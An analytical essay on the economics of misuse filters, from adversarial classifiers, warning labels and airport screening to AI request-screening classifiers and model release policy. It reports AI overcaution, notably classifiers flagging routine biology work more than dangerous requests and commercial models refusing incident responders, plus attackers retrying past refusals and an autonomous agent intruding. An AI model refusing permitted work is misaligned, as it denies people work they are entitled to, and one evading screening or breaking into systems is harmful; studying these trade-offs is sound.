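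Suppose a fraudster can post 100, 200 or 300 fake adverts a day from an account, earning 10, 20 or 30 respectively, and losing the account costs him 50. If the defender never flagged 200 but always flagged 300, he would post 200. To stop him from favouring any one level, the defender has to raise the chance of detection by 20 percentage points for each extra 10 he earns. For example, the chance could be zero at 100 adverts, 20% at 200 and 40% at 300.

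She can do this with simple rules. On a randomly chosen fifth of days she flags anyone who posts 200 or more, on another fifth she flags only those who post 300, and on the remaining days she flags nobody. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only rules like these, which flag everything above some level of reward to the attacker. This holds even if she observes many features. Standard classifiers separate normal from suspicious behaviour without regard to what attackers gain from it.

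The attacker's best response is to imitate innocent users, but only in the range where attacks bring him the most. If innocent users post 200 adverts twice as often as they post 300, he does too. The defender then gains nothing by flagging one of these amounts more often and the other less.

A better classifier should not hurt the defender in this model, because Dritsoula and colleagues show that the game is strategically equivalent to one in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed. But this assumes that the defender gains whatever the attacker loses from detection.

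Dritsoula and colleagues say their model does not fit spam, because a spammer gets nothing from an email that the filter blocks. They think it suits fake news and malicious apps, which can do harm before anyone removes them. The model is also limited because it gives attackers a fixed penalty when they are detected, whereas tax authorities, for example, usually set larger fines for larger frauds.

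### When hardening a classifier is worthwhile

Attackers can also put effort into disguising their inputs. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Developers can harden a classifier by training it on such inputs, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, ask when this trade is worthwhile. If a share r of inputs are adversarial, hardening raises overall accuracy only when

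r > Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob),

where Δacc is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs and Δrob is the accuracy gained on adversarial ones. If hardening loses 8 percentage points on ordinary inputs and gains 40 on adversarial ones, for example, it is worthwhile when more than 8/48 of inputs, or about 17%, are adversarial.

Their motivating example has a similar result. In published figures for a classifier of small photographs, hardening lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The hardened version did better overall only if more than about 17% of images were adversarial. In a second set of published results, comparing several strengths of hardening, the unhardened classifier was best when less than about 10% of images were adversarial, a lightly hardened version was best from there to about 30%, and a more strongly hardened one was best above that. Two of the four versions were never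 the best choice.

Samsinger and colleagues doubt that many classifiers face so many attacks. Attackers may control as little as 1% of inputs, in which case a rational defender would not harden the classifier even if attackers always attacked. The researchers expect attackers to always attack, because attempts cost little compared with the prize and the law rarely punishes failures. If they are right, the deterrence threshold is close to 100% in many settings, and few filters will pass it. They suggest that defenders could lower the threshold by making attacks more expensive, reducing the reward or strengthening law enforcement.

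The 17% figure assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is rarely true of misuse. If missing an attack does ten times as much harm as an error on an ordinary input, the hardening in the 8-and-40 example is worthwhile when attacks exceed about 2% of inputs. This threshold comes from applying the break-even rule to the change from one classifier to another. Hardening gains 40 points on attacks and loses 8 on everything else, a ratio of 5. At a base rate of 1%, the required ratio is 9.9, so hardening is not worthwhile.

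If attacks are costly enough to be worthwhile only against the unhardened classifier, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes uses the hardened classifier and sometimes the unhardened one, and adversarial inputs make up exactly the share at which hardening breaks even. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this equilibrium matters much in practice, because a small change by one side makes the other switch completely.

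The welfare of 947 in the running example depends on a similar balance. If the provider blocked 17 of every 19 flagged items instead of 18, attacking would become worthwhile again. Once everyone had adjusted, the attacker would send 126 items instead of 5.3, and welfare would fall to 766. A provider can largely avoid this danger by routinely blocking every flagged item. If attackers come to expect this, welfare is 950, and the provider doesn't have to maintain a delicate balance. But this habit is hard to keep up when almost every flag is a false alarm.

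### How the accuracy thresholds differ

These models and the earlier ones all contain thresholds, but the thresholds measure different things.

| Threshold | What must exceed it | What sets it | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even rule | Detection ratio | The base rate and the costs of errors to users | Harm if the provider blocks anyway, otherwise no effect |
| Attention barrier | Detection rate, for a given false alarm rate | The base rate, users' stakes and the cost of checking | No benefit |
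| Deterrence threshold for a filter | Detection rate | The attacker's costs and prize | Harm if the provider uses the filter |
| Critical rate for an alarm system | Detection rate | The hacker's gain and penalty | More hacking and usually higher losses |
| Hardening threshold | Share of inputs that are adversarial | Accuracy lost on ordinary inputs and gained on adversarial ones | The hardened classifier does worse than the ordinary one |

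A provider can estimate the break-even ratio and the hardening threshold from its own records and tests. The two deterrence thresholds depend on the attacker's finances, which the provider can't observe directly. It may learn that it has passed one of them only when attacks fall sharply.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu advise making a detection system more sensitive until it deters hackers. This works because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary investigation. When a filter blocks items automatically, each false alarm loses a legitimate item. If the 60%/15% email classifier has the same ROC curve as the firm's detection system, it can catch 90% of malicious items only at a false alarm rate of 68%. Catching 90% would deter an attacker whose items cost a tenth of the prize, but blocking so much legitimate mail would lower welfare to 324, from 802 with no filter.

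## Evidence that people check less and that attackers shift

Ball and colleagues' finding that a better filter can lower welfare depends on recipients checking less when few attacks get through, and on attackers sending more when a filter stops more. Experiments on warnings, labels and automated advice suggest that people check less, though the effects are mostly small and sometimes absent. The best-known evidence on attackers comes from airport security, where they changed methods rather than making more attempts of the same kind.

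### Do warnings on some items raise trust in the rest?

When a website puts warnings on some false headlines but misses others, readers may infer that the headlines without warnings are true. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 5,271 American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw a note on six of the twelve false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them.

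The warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for unmarked false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The increase for unmarked headlines was about a third as large as the decrease for marked ones.

A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a more noticeable warning, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, on 12 of 16 false headlines. The effects were larger:

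| Type of headline | Would share, no warnings shown | Would share, some false headlines marked |
|---|---|---|
| False and marked | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False but unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True and unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The warnings still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall. Of the 16 false headlines, participants would have shared an average of 4.8 without warnings and 3.4 with them. But if the effect on each headline stayed the same, a website that marked fewer than about 32% of false headlines would cause people to share more of them than if it used no warnings. The effect on unmarked headlines would probably be smaller in that case, because readers who know that fact-checkers check few headlines have less reason to infer anything from a missing warning.

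Trusting unmarked headlines more can be reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that readers who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will do so, whatever they think about how often fact-checkers check headlines or make errors. Recipients in Ball and colleagues' model reason in the same way about items that have passed a filter. But in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, 21.5% of the participants asked went further than the evidence allowed and thought that fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines.

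A third group in the second experiment also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. This eliminated the increase in sharing of unmarked headlines and slightly reversed it, because having no mark now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. An email provider might get a similar benefit by marking messages from senders whose identity it has confirmed.

These experiments measured belief and willingness to share, not how carefully people checked. They also differ from filtering because participants could see the flagged items. Someone whose provider blocks flagged emails sees only the rest and may have little idea how much the filter stops or misses.

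### Labels on AI-generated content

Several recent experiments have tested for the same effect with labels on AI-generated images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with images made or altered using AI. In two of the three groups, three of these six posts carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

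Both labels made labeled images seem less authentic, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Seeing labels also made unlabeled images seem more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100).

For a filter, extra trust in unlabeled images is helpful when they are real photographs and harmful when they are AI images that the labeling missed. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust rose by 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their study was too small to support strong conclusions about the difference.

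Larger studies have found mixed evidence for the effect. In two survey experiments with 11,044 participants, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labeling only some AI content made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with true claims. In two other experiments, *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence that labeling some political images made people more likely to think unlabeled ones were human-made. The labels changed people's beliefs about how the labeled images were made, but not about whether the content was true.

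Labels can also mislead people when every label is correct. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also increased belief in false claims with human-made images and reduced belief in true claims with labeled AI images. Participants seem to have treated labels about how an image was made as a sign of whether the claim was true. Someone who wants to spread a false claim could exploit this by using a real photograph.

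Other studies suggest that many people take little notice of labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether participants believed an AI model or a human expert had written them, or saw no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with a real photograph or a similar AI image. Participants were poor at recalling where the picture came from, and many thought even the real photograph was synthetic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. People who don't notice or remember labels are unlikely to draw conclusions when a label is missing.

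The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) notes that most earlier experiments used people who had signed up for online surveys, and that effects may differ between such groups. It used a probability sample of British adults and found that a label made an article seem less accurate. It measured the effect on labeled text, so it does not show whether labels raise trust in unlabeled content.

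### Do people make less effort when their tools improve?

The closest test of effort is an experiment with recruiters. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

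He randomly gave them an AI tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was almost always right, or no tool. Recruiters knew how accurate their tool was, and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted. After he excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, the results were as follows, adjusted for differences between recruiters:

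| Accuracy of the AI tool | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool. The weaker tool made people work harder, and there is no clear sign that the better one made them work less than they would have with no tool. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more information did not differ significantly between the two tools.

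The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The share of correct decisions was one percentage point lower with the better tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The confidence-weighted score, which gives more credit for confident correct decisions, was about 0.2 points lower, a borderline statistically significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

The figures for the weaker tool are also puzzling. If recruiters went against its advice 47% of the time and still made 75.4% of decisions correctly, they must have caught about 95% of its mistakes. That is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were right only 72.3% of the time. Dell'Acqua may, however, require more than a matching decision to count advice as "followed."

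Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He notes that the two tools' descriptions differed only in their accuracy figures and a few words, such as "very well" instead of "well", and that the main result was barely significant. He is more optimistic about the time and effort results. He also notes that the 85% tool would have done much better alone than the recruiters did with it, so if anything they relied on it too little.

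Dell'Acqua explains the danger with a model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI or make an effort that guarantees the right answer. As the AI improves, the recruiter follows it more often, and the decisions can become less accurate. The recruiter may still be better off by saving effort, so the employer bears the loss. This resembles the conflict between recipients and a provider that ignores the effort of checking. But the danger was probably smaller in his own experiment than in the model, because unaided effort there fell far short of guaranteeing the right answer.

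### Rare attacks are harder to spot

A filter also changes how often people encounter attacks. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks (3, 15 or 60 emails). An attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

Ball and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern. With the stakes and checking cost of the running example, recipients would fall for every attack when 1% of what reaches them is malicious, about a third of attacks at 5%, and fewer than 2% at 20%. Of the vigilance studies described here, this one comes closest to testing how recipients respond to the malicious share, although it varied that share directly and not the quality of a filter.

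The explanations differ, however. Recipients in the model stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort. Sawyer and Hancock describe a limit on human performance, in which people find rare signals harder to detect even after allowing for how seldom they occur. They conclude that as automation removes attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain.

If people cannot help becoming less vigilant, a better filter could increase the number of successful attacks even when attackers do not respond, but only if people were very careful before. For example, if a filter cuts the number of attacks that reach people from 60 to 3, at most 3 can succeed, so successes can rise only if people previously fell for fewer than 3 of the 60, or less than 5%.

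The experiment also does not show how quickly people become careful again when attacks increase. If they take days to notice, an attacker could send a large burst and profit before they react, a possibility that Ball and colleagues' model rules out. Sawyer and Hancock consider whether someone could deliberately induce this loss of vigilance in an adversary. An attacker might do so by sending very little for a while before striking.

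### What hijackers did after airports installed metal detectors

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. The policy was a success if we count only hijackings.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how six policies had changed the pattern of attacks. Their statistical method allowed each kind of attack to depend on the recent history of the others. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges became more common.

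Attacks on diplomats also fell, so not every side effect was harmful. Enders and Sandler found that some kinds of attack tend to rise and fall together, while others replace one another. A measure against one kind of attack can therefore reduce a second kind and increase a third.

Earlier work by the same researchers supports this finding, though it is not an independent replication. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. In a separate comparison of four policies between 1973 and 1986, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged metal detectors the most successful.

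According to the University of Alabama's account, Enders found that other complex operations, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. If so, the total number of such attacks did not fall. But the harm could still have fallen a great deal, because a hijacking can endanger hundreds of passengers and a kidnapping may have one victim.

Counts of attacks can also make a policy look more successful than it is. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from attacking facilities to attacking people, recorded incidents may have fallen but the harm to people was greater.

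The evidence is too weak to show how large the shift was. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism policies. It accepts that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but says only that attackers "may" also have shifted to other kinds of attack. Airports across the country adopted screening at about the same time, so researchers could not compare them with similar airports that had not. Other changes in 1973 might therefore have affected the results.

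### Changing methods is different from sending more

Hijackers responded to metal detectors by making fewer attempts, whereas Ball and colleagues' result requires an attacker who keeps using the same channel and sends more until enough gets through. Fewer attempts are what one would expect when each attempt is costly and failure may mean prison. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) similarly describes defensive measures as ways to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. Hijacking is therefore more like the costly attacks that a good filter can deter than like free emails.

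Deterrence can be worth less than it seems if the attacker moves to another channel. In the earlier example where each email costs a fraudster a tenth of the prize, committing to use the 95%/5% filter stops him and raises welfare from 802 to 950. If he turns to text messages instead, each successful fraud does 10 of harm. He had 19.8 successes by email, so about 15 by text would cancel the gain. The email provider would record that his email fraud had stopped, whether or not he switched to texts.

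None of these studies measured whether the attackers' response cancelled the whole gain from a better filter. The experiments on warnings, labels and vigilance kept the attacks fixed, so they could only show how people react. The research on terrorism followed attackers, but it examined what happened when a new defence was introduced, and it counted attacks rather than total harm.

A company could get closer to an answer with its own data, but an ordinary product trial would not be enough. If an email provider gave a better filter to a random 1% of its users, attackers would have little reason to change what they send, so the trial would show the filter's full gain without the attackers' response. To capture that response, the provider would have to upgrade whole regions or services that attackers can tell apart, then wait for attackers to adjust.

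Ball and colleagues' model predicts that, in such a test, if attacks are free and the provider starts using the 95%/5% filter, attackers will send 19 times as many malicious items, and almost as many will succeed as before. If the number of successful attacks fell sharply and stayed low, the model would be wrong about that service, unless the attackers had moved somewhere the provider wasn't monitoring.

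## Classifiers that screen requests to AI models

When an AI company's classifier refuses a request for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the sender can try another company's model or download one and run it without a filter. Displacement is therefore a bigger concern for AI models than for email, where a fraudster who wants to reach a provider's users has to get past that provider's filter.

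Ball and colleagues' model also assumes that the person who receives a malicious item is its victim, and that the victim's readiness to check limits how much attackers send. When an AI model answers a malicious request, the attacker receives the answer and the victims are third parties who never see it, so they cannot start checking answers if misuse becomes more common.

Their result that a better filter can lower welfare (Theorem 6.2) therefore does not carry over directly. With request screening, a better classifier reduces harm as long as it stops some attackers who cannot get equal help elsewhere. It can still lower welfare if it refuses too many legitimate requests or leads a company to release a model that would otherwise have been too dangerous.

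Attackers still adapt, and they can try again after a refusal. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that it catches all 20 is 36%, and an attacker may need just one good answer. A detection rate measured on single requests can therefore greatly overstate the share of misuse that a classifier prevents. Companies can limit the number of attempts by closing accounts after repeated refusals.

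### A break-even rule with displacement

The break-even rule for email can be adapted to AI requests. Let t be the share of misuse that the classifier stops after attackers adapt, and s the share of attackers who would get equal help elsewhere. A successful misuse does harm H, and a legitimate request brings a benefit b. As before, q is the share of requests that are malicious and π1 is the false alarm rate, here the share of legitimate requests that the classifier refuses.

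As with email, the harm prevented has to exceed the benefit lost. But each correct refusal now prevents an average harm of only (1−s)·H, because a share s of the attackers do the same damage with another model. The classifier does more good than harm when

t/π1 > ((1−q)/q) · b/((1−s)·H).

The table shows how high the detection ratio must be if 1 request in 100,000 is malicious and a legitimate request is worth 1.

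| Harm from one successful misuse | No attacker has an alternative | Half do | 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

If every attacker can get equal help elsewhere, no classifier is worth having, however accurate it is. But legitimate users can switch too, and a wrongful refusal does little harm to those who do. If a share u of legitimate users can get equal help elsewhere, the right side of the rule is multiplied by 1−u. When u equals s, the share of attackers who can do the same, switching doesn't change the ratio needed. Switching weakens the case for a classifier only when attackers find substitutes more easily than legitimate users do.

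### When the harm is severe

Even a weak classifier can be worthwhile if misuse is harmful enough. If a successful misuse does a million times as much harm as a legitimate request does good, and half of attackers have another way to do the same harm, stopping one misuse prevents as much expected harm as 500,000 legitimate requests do good. If one in 100,000 requests is misuse, a classifier that stops only 20% of misuse prevents expected harm equal to the benefit of 100,000 legitimate requests for every 100,000 requests it screens. If it wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, it loses the benefit of only about 5,000.

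The ratio needed in this case is 0.2, which even a classifier that refused requests at random would exceed. Such a classifier would help because the average request has an expected harm of 5 and a benefit of only 1. A company in this position should also compare its classifier with refusing everything. The next table makes this comparison for 100,000 requests. It assumes that half of attackers have an alternative and leaves out the harm they would do anyway.

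| Share of misuse stopped / false alarm rate | Welfare if a misuse does 1,000 of harm | Welfare if it does 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 99,500 | −400,000 |
| 20% / 5% | 94,600 | −305,000 |
| 95% / 5% | 95,000 | 70,000 |
| 95% / 0.1% | 99,900 | 74,900 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the weakest classifier is much better than none, but the company would do better still by not offering the model. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the classifier must stop more than 81% of misuse before the model is worth offering. In the left-hand column, false alarms matter far more, and even the 95%/5% classifier does more harm than good.

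A company that considered only misuse would refuse everything in both cases. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a version of this for training in which one model plays an attacker and another a defender. They assume that a conversation does no harm if the defender refuses every request. The defender's score depends only on whether harm occurs, so always refusing gets the best possible score whatever the attacker does. The result is an equilibrium in which the defender is useless as a model.

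La Malfa and colleagues propose choosing the most helpful defender among those that never allow harm. This avoids pointless refusals, but it still gives preventing harm absolute priority over helpfulness. The break-even rule allows a trade-off between the two, which makes more sense for moderate harms such as spam. But it requires an estimate of H, and estimates for the gravest kinds of misuse may differ by several orders of magnitude.

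### Published error rates

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results for what it calls constitutional classifiers, which screen both requests and answers. It trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded when classifiers were added. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

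The 2025 classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, so their detection ratio was about 250. If a misuse does 1,000 of harm and half of attackers have an alternative, the required ratio is 200, which the classifiers just exceed. However, determined testers have defeated deployed classifiers, so the share of misuse stopped may be much lower in practice. If it were 50%, the ratio would be about 130, which is too low. If a misuse did 10,000 of harm, stopping only 10% would be enough.

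A lower false alarm rate makes up for a lot of missed misuse. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a classifier that stopped only 20% of misuse would have a ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate of 400.

Independent results for biology are much worse. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six freely available classifiers on 33 requests with a hidden dangerous purpose and 40 routine research tasks. Each classifier judged every request three times, and the majority verdict counted. LatchBio gives both error rates for four of them:

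| Classifier | Dangerous requests flagged | Routine requests flagged | Detection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | 0.9 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | More than 50% | Less than 0.5 |

Three of the four classifiers flagged routine work more often than dangerous requests. The average score Shieldstral gave routine tasks was about fourteen times the average it gave dangerous requests. Changing the score threshold for flagging could not fix this, because Shieldstral had ranked the requests in the wrong order.

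The reasons the classifiers gave also suggest that they were not detecting the danger. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to dangerous requests. It flagged most of the dangerous requests as misuse of computer code. Routine tasks that mentioned a well-known disease, such as Ebola or malaria, were the most likely to trigger the classifiers, even when the work was defensive.

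These results have several caveats. With only 33 dangerous requests, the 76% figure could plausibly be from 59% to 87%. Most of the classifiers were built for general safety rather than biology. Careless attackers, who do not hide their purpose, may also be easier to catch. And a commercial service has other safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse. But in earlier work on the complete services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, LatchBio found that all four tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than requests with a hidden risk.

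The false alarm rates that Anthropic and LatchBio report differ so much partly because they cover different kinds of requests. Few ordinary requests relate to dangerous biology. If 1% of requests concern biology and a classifier wrongly refuses 30% of those and nothing else, its overall false alarm rate is only 0.3%. A developer could truthfully report this figure even if biologists found the service almost unusable.

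It is therefore better to apply the break-even rule to each field separately. Suppose that 1 biology request in 1,000 is malicious and that half of attackers have an alternative. A classifier with Llama Guard 4's error rates is then the best choice only if one misuse does between about 1,400 and 3,700 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good. Answering every biology request is better below that range, and refusing them all is better above it. For a 95%/5% classifier, the range runs from about 105 to 38,000. A weak classifier can therefore be better than answering everything whenever the harm is severe enough, but it is better than both answering everything and refusing everything only in a narrow range.

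### When classifiers refuse defenders

An average false alarm rate also doesn't show that some refusals do more harm than others. People who investigate cyberattacks have to work with the same commands and malicious code as the attackers, so classifiers are especially likely to block their requests, even though these investigators may need help urgently.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Its security team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the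 usual days.

Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first. According to Fortune (2026), the company identified them in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and said they had "refused a large part of that work".

Wrongly refusing a small number of such requests can do more harm than all other wrongful refusals combined. Suppose 1 legitimate request in 10,000 comes from an incident responder and is worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. If the classifier refuses 90% of responders' requests and 0.38% of other legitimate requests, then for every 10,000 legitimate requests, responders lose on average the value of 900 ordinary requests, while everyone else loses the value of 38. The overall false alarm rate would still be only 0.39%.

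Hugging Face lost less than this because it found a substitute. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. A small company without the necessary hardware or staff might not be able to do this.

The incident led some people to call for fewer restrictions. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who argued that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. In terms of the break-even rule, he worries that s exceeds u. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

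The incident is also weak evidence about how classifiers affect attackers. The intruding agent came from OpenAI's own internal tests, which ran with reduced safeguards, so it did not have to get past the filters that customers face. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody compared the models under matched conditions or measured how often providers refuse legitimate security work. The incident shows that a harmful refusal can happen, but not how common such refusals are.

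### How quickly attackers find substitutes

The share of attackers with an alternative depends largely on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best commercial ones. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as commercial models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's tests from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

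Price is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. The institute estimated that a large simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same number of tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also has open weights. These estimates use advertised model prices and exclude staff, access to targets and the other costs of an attack.

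If the lag is about six months, a classifier on a new model may lose much of its value within a year. Suppose a misuse does 100,000 of harm, and the share of attackers with an equally good alternative rises from 20% at the model's release to 80% a year later. With the base rate used above, the required detection ratio rises from 1.25 to 5. A company could respond by loosening the filter on its older models while keeping a strict one on its newest.

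But the release of an equally good open-weight model does not immediately give every attacker a substitute. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A government could do this easily, but a lone criminal probably could not. Commey therefore treats the time each group needs to find a substitute as a separate quantity, which nobody has measured well.

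His model has sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic ones and a large population of defenders. At any moment, each sophisticated adversary or defender without a substitute has a fixed chance of finding one. If adversaries find them at a rate of λ per year, the share with a substitute after T years is

s = 1 − e^(−λT).

For his main illustration, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries find a substitute model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. After a year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders have one. With both figures included, the detection ratio needed to break even rises by only 28%, because many wrongly refused defenders have also found another model. Leaving out the defenders' substitutes would make the increase appear to be 159%.

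Opportunistic attackers provide a stronger reason to use classifiers, because they lack the skill or patience to find substitutes and a refusal is more likely to stop them. Commey makes this point about the default safeguards on open-weight models. He assumes a skilled user can remove these safeguards, but they can still be worth including if they deter enough casual misuse.

For example, he supposes that casual misuse would do 0.62 units of harm a year and that default safeguards would deter 62% of it, preventing 0.38 units. The safeguards would also make defenders 13% less effective. If defenders would otherwise prevent 1.5 units of harm a year, this loses 0.20 units, and other legitimate users lose 0.06. The net gain is about 0.13 units a year, even though the safeguards do nothing to stop sophisticated attackers.

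Commey also compares four release policies: keeping a model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with default safeguards, and publishing it with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, giving defenders early access in 31%, keeping control in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. For example, keeping control was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

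### Alternatives to refusing everyone

A provider can reduce the harm from wrongful refusals by screening trusted users less strictly. According to CNA, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a trusted access programme after the attack so that Hugging Face's staff could use OpenAI's models for defence. Under the break-even rule, if misuse is 100 times rarer among users whose identity and work the provider has checked, a classifier needs a detection ratio about 100 times higher to be worth using on them. A weak classifier may therefore be worth using on the public but not on these users. The main danger is that an attacker could steal a trusted user's credentials.

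A provider can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does with questions about cybersecurity, according to CNA. Legitimate users still get an answer, so they lose less than they would from a refusal, and attackers get less dangerous help than the stronger model would give. But sending requests to a weaker model would not have solved Hugging Face's problem if that model had also refused or been unable to do the analysis.

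Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, suggest making such decisions with Stackelberg security games, a kind of model that police use to schedule airport patrols. Companies could use them to decide which AI model should handle each task, which training data to audit and which subjects human reviewers should test most. Reviewers might spend more time on medicine than on coding, for example, if errors in medicine were rarer but did more harm. They would also randomize their checks so that attackers could not find unwatched areas.

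The proposal has no results yet, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs it requires are hard to estimate. Airport police know which terminals they have to protect, but an AI company may not know in advance what kinds of misuse a new model makes possible.

A developer can give trusted defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before anyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the developer first chooses how long to withhold the model from attackers. Attackers then race to exploit software flaws before defenders repair them.

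The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the released patch, and write a program that exploits it. Each step has some chance of success every week, and a better model raises that chance. If both sides get the same model at once, both speed up, but the attacker still has fewer steps.

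Landolt and colleagues compared five models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides had the same model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 with the oldest to 0.34 with the newest, while the defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only its predecessor, losses fell to 9.5. After accounting for the drawbacks of delay, the best head start for a defender with Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

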